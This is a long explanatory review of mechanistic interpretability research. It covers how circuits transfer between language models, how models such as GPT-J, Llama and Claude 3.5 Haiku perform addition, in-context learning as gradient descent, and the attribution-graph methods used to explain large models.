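The models also differed in some details. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, although larger Pythia models did. Negative name movers in GPT-2 small make its answers worse by lowering the right name's logit, whereas heads of the same type in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's logit. Larger models generally had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits might be less consistent in other model families or on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms.

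Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 suggests that the family does matter. He counted how many heads he had to ablate, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

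Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several heads share some of their weights, including $W_V$. He concludes that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on architecture than on model size, and that large models with this design may be easier to study than people assume.

The counts are not directly comparable, though, because ablating one shared set of weights in these Qwen models disables six or seven heads at once. The critical weights for both indirect objects and facts were in the first layer, so they may do something the model needs for many tasks rather than belong to a specific circuit. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data and methods. Separating these causes would require models that differ only in their type of attention.

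### The same task in different words

A circuit may not even hold for other prompts in the same model. Wang and colleagues described an algorithm for GPT-2 small that discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this algorithm on prompts that repeat both names. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, the sentence "Mary was happy" follows, and then John hands someone a drink. Some prompts also include a third "Mary". When both names appear twice, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. When "Mary" appears more often than "John", it should arguably discard "Mary".

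The model still preferred "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly. The figures are the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names:

| | "Mary" once | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit found for these prompts | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on prompts the circuit should not have been able to handle. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to mean-ablate every connection outside the circuit. This includes the connections that carry information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Only the second "John" can then trigger the signal for a repeated name, so the ablation itself marks "John" as the name to avoid.

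When the team searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. Each extra "Mary" added ten connections to the original 110. Part of the search started from the old circuit, which favoured finding the same heads again, but a separate search with path patching also found no important new heads.

Nainani and colleagues describe this as surprisingly good generalisation. That is fair for the components, but Wang's algorithm does not explain how the model chooses when both names are repeated. One previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer, which partly explains the choice. The researchers left the rest for future work.

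Even when the heads stay the same, the information passing between them can change. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by splitting a head's attention score into parts:

$$x_i^\top\,\Omega\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Each $k$ is a narrow channel through which earlier components can influence the score. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the directions that the channel reads at the two positions, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. The researchers removed contributions one at a time, largest first, until the head stopped attending to the word. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention.

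On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's were more sensitive to small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues tried the task in four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language, which a diagram of which heads matter would not show.

Newer models show a similar contrast between large and small components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. With one search method, these shared components made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual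 neurons.

Ablating the circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so the high figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The choice of search method also mattered a great deal. Circuits that two methods found for the same task in the same model overlapped by 0.23 on average (1 means identical), while circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A low overlap between circuits in two models could therefore come from differences between the search methods rather than between the models.

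### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some circuits in large models have no counterpart in smaller ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely better than guessing. It did slightly better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so part of its difficulty was matching an answer to its letter.

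The usual methods worked on the large model. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's logit. When researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. They don't attend to the text of the answers, so earlier components must already have identified the right one. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the information these heads use to choose a letter to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as "third item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

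Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introduction made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. The team's description of what the heads do on ordinary questions only partly predicted what happened with other labels.

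### Which claims have transferred

Claims about types of component have held up best across models. Induction heads and previous-token heads appear in models of many sizes, and induction heads also appear in several model families. Both types seem to develop in a consistent order and at consistent points in training, but nearly all the evidence comes from the Pythia family, so another family trained on different data might not follow the same schedule. None of these comparisons tested whether corresponding heads occupy the same region of weight space.

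Claims about which specific heads perform a task have not held in other models, and they can stop being true as a single model trains. Researchers also cannot assume that a type of head is equally important in a larger model, or that an explanation will hold for prompts unlike those they tested. The algorithm for identifying indirect objects and the description of Chinchilla's heads both did not fully hold on new prompts, even in the models where they were found.

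Researchers can still use an earlier analysis as a list of things to look for in a new model. They can test directly for name movers or induction heads, then use interventions to check what those heads do. Trott considers the objection that automatic tools will make such transfer unnecessary because they could quickly find the circuits in each new model. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences. Results from two current tools also agree so little on the same task in the same model that researchers can't yet rely on such tools to replace what they have learned from earlier models.

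## Whether large language models use the algorithms found in single-task networks

GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen were all trained on ordinary text, so it isn't very surprising that they share some components. The networks that add by rotation were trained only on sums, and on the same ones thousands of times. A language model's training text includes a sum like "36+59=" now and then, and hardly ever addition modulo 113. If a language model nevertheless adds by rotation, that is much stronger evidence for universality than anything in the comparisons between language models.

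### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Like Nanda's network, all three represent each of these numbers and each answer as a single token.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period is the number of steps after which a wave repeats, so a wave with period 10 has the same value at 6, 16 and 26. For numbers up to 99, the activations also moved along a nearly straight line as the number grew. The researchers combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation $h_a$ at the number $a$:

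$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big].$$

They used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and fitted the matrix $C$ to the activations. With one period, the curve is an ordinary helix, which circles while moving along a line. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles and one line.

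To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. They then patched in various approximations of that activation instead and measured how much each one raised the right answer's logit at its best layer.

| Patched in at the first number | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
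| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Ablating the helix directions did about as much damage as ablating the whole activation. The helix did worse on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the nine directions of greatest variation scored 6.65, so the activations must contain something about numbers that the formula omits.

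On these circles, 36 + 59 works like the rotations modulo 113:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

Suppose the logits were an equally weighted sum of cosines, one for each circle. The right answer, 95, would score 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 would each score 1.12, but 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because numbers ten apart fall at the same point on three of the four circles. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether a failure to carry explained the errors, but answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the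 sum required a carry. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10.

They also have a plausible explanation for why a model would use circles when it already has a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. A small error in position is much more likely to give the wrong number on a line with a hundred closely spaced points than on a circle with ten.

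In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons are enough to get 80% of the prompts right when the rest are mean-ablated. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

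Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not determine how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect that these layers use the trigonometric addition formulas, but could not isolate that computation. Most of the disagreement over modular addition was about this same step, and taking midpoints, as in the Pizza algorithm, could also produce a helix for $a+b$. The evidence therefore does not establish that the model uses the Clock algorithm. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for $a+b$ had a weaker effect on the answer, and the researchers think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

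### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four arithmetic operations, using only prompts that the models answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 96%. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each operation.

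The team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and looked at which answers its output favoured. One neuron that is active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons follow similarly narrow rules, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists some based on ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands. No single neuron determines the answer, but many neurons each add a small amount to the correct answer's logit.

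Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They counted a match when the overlap between the prompts that most activated the neuron and those the rule predicted met a threshold of 0.6, so some matches may be loose. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that satisfied it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off as many neurons from rules that didn't apply. This is good evidence that the neurons roughly implement the rules they were matched to.

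They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic reasonably well. The rules accumulated gradually, and ablating the relevant neurons ruined the answers at every stage. They found no sign that this mechanism had replaced an earlier one, the way rotation replaces memorisation in a small network.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a collection of narrow rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. But someone who looked at Nanda's network one neuron at a time would also find such rules. The plot of a neuron tuned to frequency 14, for example, would look like a rule about remainders after division by eight. The algorithm becomes visible only when you consider all the neurons with that frequency and see how their phases fit together. Nikankin and colleagues treated the rules as an unordered collection, so they could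 easily have missed this kind of organisation, though there may have been none.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how their own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59 they found two main paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
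- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that particular pair, which in turn activates one for a sum ending in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximate path only needs to give an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, and the model doesn't need to carry. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which would be the same kind of mistake as GPT-J's, although GPT-J is a different model.

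Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92, so the labels don't describe everything these features do.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 is there for a reason. Suppose a unit receives one contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero. Write $f(a,b)$ for the total. Then

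$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Consider the case where a unit adds one number for each digit and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to a positive number. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same number, so the unit must also be active for at least one of them. It therefore can't respond only to pairs that sum to 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which in Haiku resembles looking up an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

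The model also uses the table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Nothing in the attribution graph corresponds to this method, which is the one taught in schools. The model was trained on many explanations of the school method and can repeat one without any record of what its layers did. A model's description of its algorithm is therefore poor evidence of what the algorithm is.

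### Where the accounts of addition conflict

The accounts seem to conflict largely because they describe different stages of the computation. Haiku's last-digit path contains the same information as the circle with period 10, and its approximate path has the same function as the line and the circle with period 100. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' rules also concern a range or a remainder. In all three accounts, the model computes the answer's rough size and remainder separately, then combines them.

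The evidence conflicts over whether a language model gets the remainder by rotation or from a table. Rotation uses one procedure for every pair of digits, while a table has a separate entry for each pair. The two would fail differently, because damage to a table could make the model get 6 + 9 wrong but still get 7 + 8 right. Haiku's features suggest a table. Some of them also respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that a few waves don't describe well. GPT-J's periodic neurons suggest something closer to rotation, but nobody has yet explained the decisive step.

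Longer numbers may require another method. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. It also describes an account of ten-digit addition in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary, so the result is off by one. Neither Haiku's two paths nor GPT-J's circles explain how a model adds ten-digit numbers.

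### The same circle, a different calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. The question is addition modulo 12, and the model represents the months on a circle in calendar order, but it does not find the answer by rotating August halfway round.

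They used interchange interventions with linear alignment maps. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% success. Just after it, they could swap the answer but could no longer cleanly swap the starting month, so the MLP must have combined the two inputs. Yet they found no circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

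The most convincing experiments swapped activations between tasks. When the researchers patched the activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across the month problems, it output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers after patching. If the model had already reduced the sums modulo 12, they would have produced the same number. The researchers had not trained the alignment maps on these swaps between tasks, so it is hard to argue that the maps did the addition.

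This also explains some of the model's mistakes. It got 82% of the month questions right when the number of months to add was at most 12, and most of its errors occurred when the answer fell in the next year. When it got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, patching showed that in 63% of cases it had computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it to the right month.

To do the addition, Llama uses something like the small networks' waves, but with the periods of decimal numbers instead of the period of the task. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that contribute to ordinary sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum for waves of one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Directions fitted on ordinary sums could also steer the answers to questions about months, although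 the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal.

If researchers had stopped after finding the circle, they would have attributed the wrong algorithm to the model. Two networks share a representation if they store something in the same form, but they share an algorithm only if they also perform the same operations on it in the same order. Establishing that requires interventions on the intermediate steps.

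Even the resemblance between representations can be superficial. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including newer ones such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They also found them in GloVe, an older method that only learns vectors for words, and in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, which involves no model. People write round numbers more often than others, and that alone produces a regular pattern.

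They therefore asked whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. A strong wave doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, $r + Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number of tens. If $B$ is 0.01, then 23 becomes 3.02 and 43 becomes 3.04, and the last digit is easy to read. If $B$ is 1, then 14, 23 and 32 all become 5. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the average embedding for each last digit.

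Fu and colleagues trained several types of network on the same 10 billion tokens. They could read a number's last digit from a transformer's embeddings with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger wave with period 10 but scored no better than chance. They cite Nanda's work as an example of inferring modular structure from a spectrum alone. This is unfair to Nanda's team, who also ablated the frequencies, but finding the same waves in a large model is not enough to show that it has modular structure.

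### In-context learning as gradient descent

The idea that a language model runs a recognisable algorithm has been developed furthest for in-context learning. In 2022, two teams, one led by Ekin Akyürek and the other by Johannes von Oswald, proposed that transformers learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the basic method of training neural networks, and it changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The transformer would update the weights of a much smaller model represented in its activations, rather than its own weights.

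Both teams studied linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ for some hidden vector $w$, and then a new input $x_q$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. Gradient descent could start from $w = 0$ and try to reduce the error

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of size $\eta$ leads to $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which predicts

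$$w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (x_i\cdot x_q)\,y_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the $y_i$, and an attention head computes weighted sums. If the head leaves out the softmax, its weights can be set so that the attention score is $x_i\cdot x_q$, the copied value is $y_i$, and the output is multiplied by $\eta/n$. The head then performs exactly one step of gradient descent. If it also replaces each $y_i$ in the prompt with the remaining error, the next layer can perform another step.

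With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the first layer computes $w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$ and predicts 3. The errors on the two examples are then 1 and 2, so the second layer adds $0.1 \times (1 + 4) = 0.5$ to the weight and predicts 4.5. Further layers approach the correct answer, 6.

This construction proves that a transformer could learn this way. To test whether training produces such a transformer, von Oswald's team trained a single layer of attention without softmax on randomly generated regression problems. Its predictions closely matched those of one gradient descent step, as did their sensitivity to changes in the input. Deeper networks matched a modified version of gradient descent better than the standard version.

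Akyürek's team trained more ordinary transformers and found that the algorithm that best matched a network depended on the network's depth and on how noisy the data were. Some networks behaved like gradient descent and others like exact formulas for the best-fitting line. Gradient descent approaches the same line after enough steps, so similar predictions can't show which method a deep network uses. The team also decoded the hidden $w$ from the later layers' activations, but this doesn't by itself show that the network uses $w$.

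Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that neither the small transformers nor the construction resembles a pretrained language model. The small transformers had been trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, whereas language models pick up this ability from predicting ordinary text. The weights in the construction have a special structure that real models' weights lack.

Their objection about the order of examples is easier to test. The sum in the construction is the same in any order, but language models' answers often change with the order. This rules out the simple construction but not the whole family, because a version of gradient descent that takes one example at a time would also depend on order. The team also compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same examples, and found that the two changed its output probabilities in different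 ways. This comparison doesn't test the original proposal directly, because training LLaMA's own weights is not the same as updating a small model inside its activations.

Even so, the burden of proof is on those who think the result carries over to large language models. In the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the heads that mattered most for in-context learning represented which task the examples demonstrated. If the model already knows the task from training, such as giving the opposite of a word, representing the task could be enough without anything like regression. A convincing case for gradient descent would require locating the small model's weights in a pretrained model's activations, swapping them between prompts and predicting the new answers.

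### What transfer depends on

These cases suggest that a large model uses the same algorithm as a small one when the two solve much the same problem, which happens less often than one might expect.

The small networks had to be exactly right. Nanda's network trained for thousands of passes under weight decay, and a method that was right only most of the time would have kept adding to its loss. Under that pressure, very different networks find similar solutions. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a small image generator to add modulo 23. Given pictures of two letters that stand for numbers, it has to draw the letter for their sum. It also groks, represents the numbers as waves and combines them using the trigonometric addition formulas. By contrast, getting some sums wrong adds very little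 to a language model's loss, since arithmetic is a small part of its training text. A neuron that only narrows the answer to a range already improves the model's predictions, which fits the gradual accumulation of rules in Pythia.

A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, which favours methods that work across tasks over the neatest method for any one task. A network trained only on months could be expected to rotate around a circle of 12. Llama already has neurons for adding decimal numbers, and to use them for months it only has to convert the months to numbers and the result back to a month. Sharing has limits, though. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation mattered only for that operation.

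The way a model splits numbers into tokens changes the problem it has to solve, and can turn ordinary addition into modular addition. GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361 and Llama 3 for every number up to 999, but Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits and has to combine them. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of tokens by training models on addition from scratch. When an answer takes several tokens of three digits each, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1000, and circles form. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles form depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights.

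Memorising often makes sense in a large model. A table of one-digit sums has only 100 entries, and the model can use it in citations and tax forms as well as in arithmetic. Haiku's table is part of the general solution, unlike the memorised sums that weight decay removes from a small network. Researchers who expect to find either an algorithm or a memorised list may miss a procedure that looks up some of its steps.

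### Are toy tasks worth studying?

Stephen Casper (scasper on LessWrong) objects that studying toy tasks favours methods that work only on toy tasks. Researchers pick a problem whose solution they can recognise, then develop tools that recognise it. When those tools succeed, researchers learn little about a model whose algorithm nobody has written down.

Work on arithmetic gives some support to the view that methods and expectations from small networks can mislead researchers studying large ones. The Fourier transform helped identify the algorithm for modular addition, but it also finds peaks in a table of word counts, which performs no computation. Researchers also came to expect circles from studying small networks, and the circle they found in representations of the months suggested an algorithm that Llama doesn't use.

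The best defence of studying small networks is that they supply precise hypotheses and expose bad standards of evidence, which is useful even if large models turn out to use different algorithms. Feucht and colleagues knew what rotation modulo 12 would look like, so they could check for it and rule it out. Without that prediction, a circle in the activations and correct answers about months might have seemed explanation enough. Researchers also learned from small networks that two formulas can fit the same logits and that a faithful circuit can be the wrong one. Both problems would have been much harder to notice in Llama.

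This defence is stronger for testing explanations than for finding them. Every successful account of arithmetic in a language model so far has relied on mathematics that people already knew, such as remainders, waves and tables of sums. Casper's objection would be much weaker if researchers used methods developed on small networks to find a previously unknown algorithm in a large model, and then confirmed it by intervention. The work on addition comes closest to this. Researchers traced features in Haiku without first deciding what the algorithm should be, and found that it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which few people would have proposed in advance.

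## How much of a large model current methods explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. This explains one behaviour of a model that also translates, writes poems and refuses requests. The share of the whole model that researchers can explain depends on what they count.

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model does, so researchers can't calculate what share of its behaviours has been explained. They could instead measure how much of the computation on a single input an explanation captures. Or they could build the explanation into a working model, run it in place of the original and measure how much of the performance remains. Wang's 87% for the indirect-object circuit measures remaining performance, but only on one type of sentence, whereas a replacement for a whole model has to handle any text.

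Different measures of how much of a model has been explained can give very different results. A replacement model that handled only grammar and common phrases would predict many of the words in ordinary text, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why the original model refuses a request.

### A replacement model built from features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacements for two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers. They kept the attention heads and replaced the MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with a much larger number of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers call this a cross-layer transcoder. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature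 activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the real MLP output $y^\ell$ and penalises features for being active. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 of its 30 million features are active on each token.

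When the researchers replaced the small model's MLP layers with the features, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. On the other hand, the test still used the original attention heads, so the features replaced only part of the model's computation. Reconstruction error was also higher for Haiku, at 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

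### Tracing one prompt

A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, that supplies whatever the features miss. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the model's output, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make the output match even if there were no features.

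The researchers can now draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. With everything else frozen, the strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

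For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate other features that favour the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. Together, these raise the logit for "DAG".

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so researchers prune the parts that influence the output least. They can usually remove 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

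Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose a word in the prompt affects the output through a chain of three features, and each feature and the output get 90% of their input from the previous step in the chain and 10% from an error term. Completeness is then 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^4$, or 0.66, because 10% of the remaining influence comes from an error term at each of the four steps.

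On one example prompt, the real scores were 0.80 and 0.61. These scores are the most direct estimate of how much of the computation on a single input the method captures, but they overstate it in two ways. They exclude the calculation of the attention patterns, which the method takes as given, and a feature counts as explained even if no one can say what it stands for. Ameisen's team found that they had mislabelled features even for addition, where they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums. From text examples alone, they had taken the feature for the digits 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5.

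### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step through Texas, because the explanation predicted that answer.

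"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and changing them changed the word at the end of the next line. The method found such features in only about half of the poems examined, so either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the method doesn't always detect the planning.

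More systematic tests gave weaker results. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the discrepancies grew with every further layer. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the usual intervention holds the activations in a range of layers at values taken from the replacement model. Lindsey's team therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

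The design of the replacement may distort the explanation. Each of its features can write to many layers at once, which shortens the paths in the graph. On one prompt, the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Short paths are easier to read, but the original model may take the longer route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose circuit is known. The transcoder can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same answers. For instance, if a model first computed "a AND b" and then combined the result with c, a single early feature could respond to all three inputs and write the answer directly to the later layer. The graph would then omit the intermediate result, although finding such results is the main reason to draw a graph.

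One way to avoid reconstruction error is to trace the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Ameisen's team had found neurons clearly worse, but their comparison was with transcoders, not sparse autoencoders.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues are unusual in reporting how often their method fails. They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask Haiku, so it doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of the model's behaviour.

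Many of the failures come from attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which the older work on induction heads does explain. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model attended to the right option but not how it identified that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

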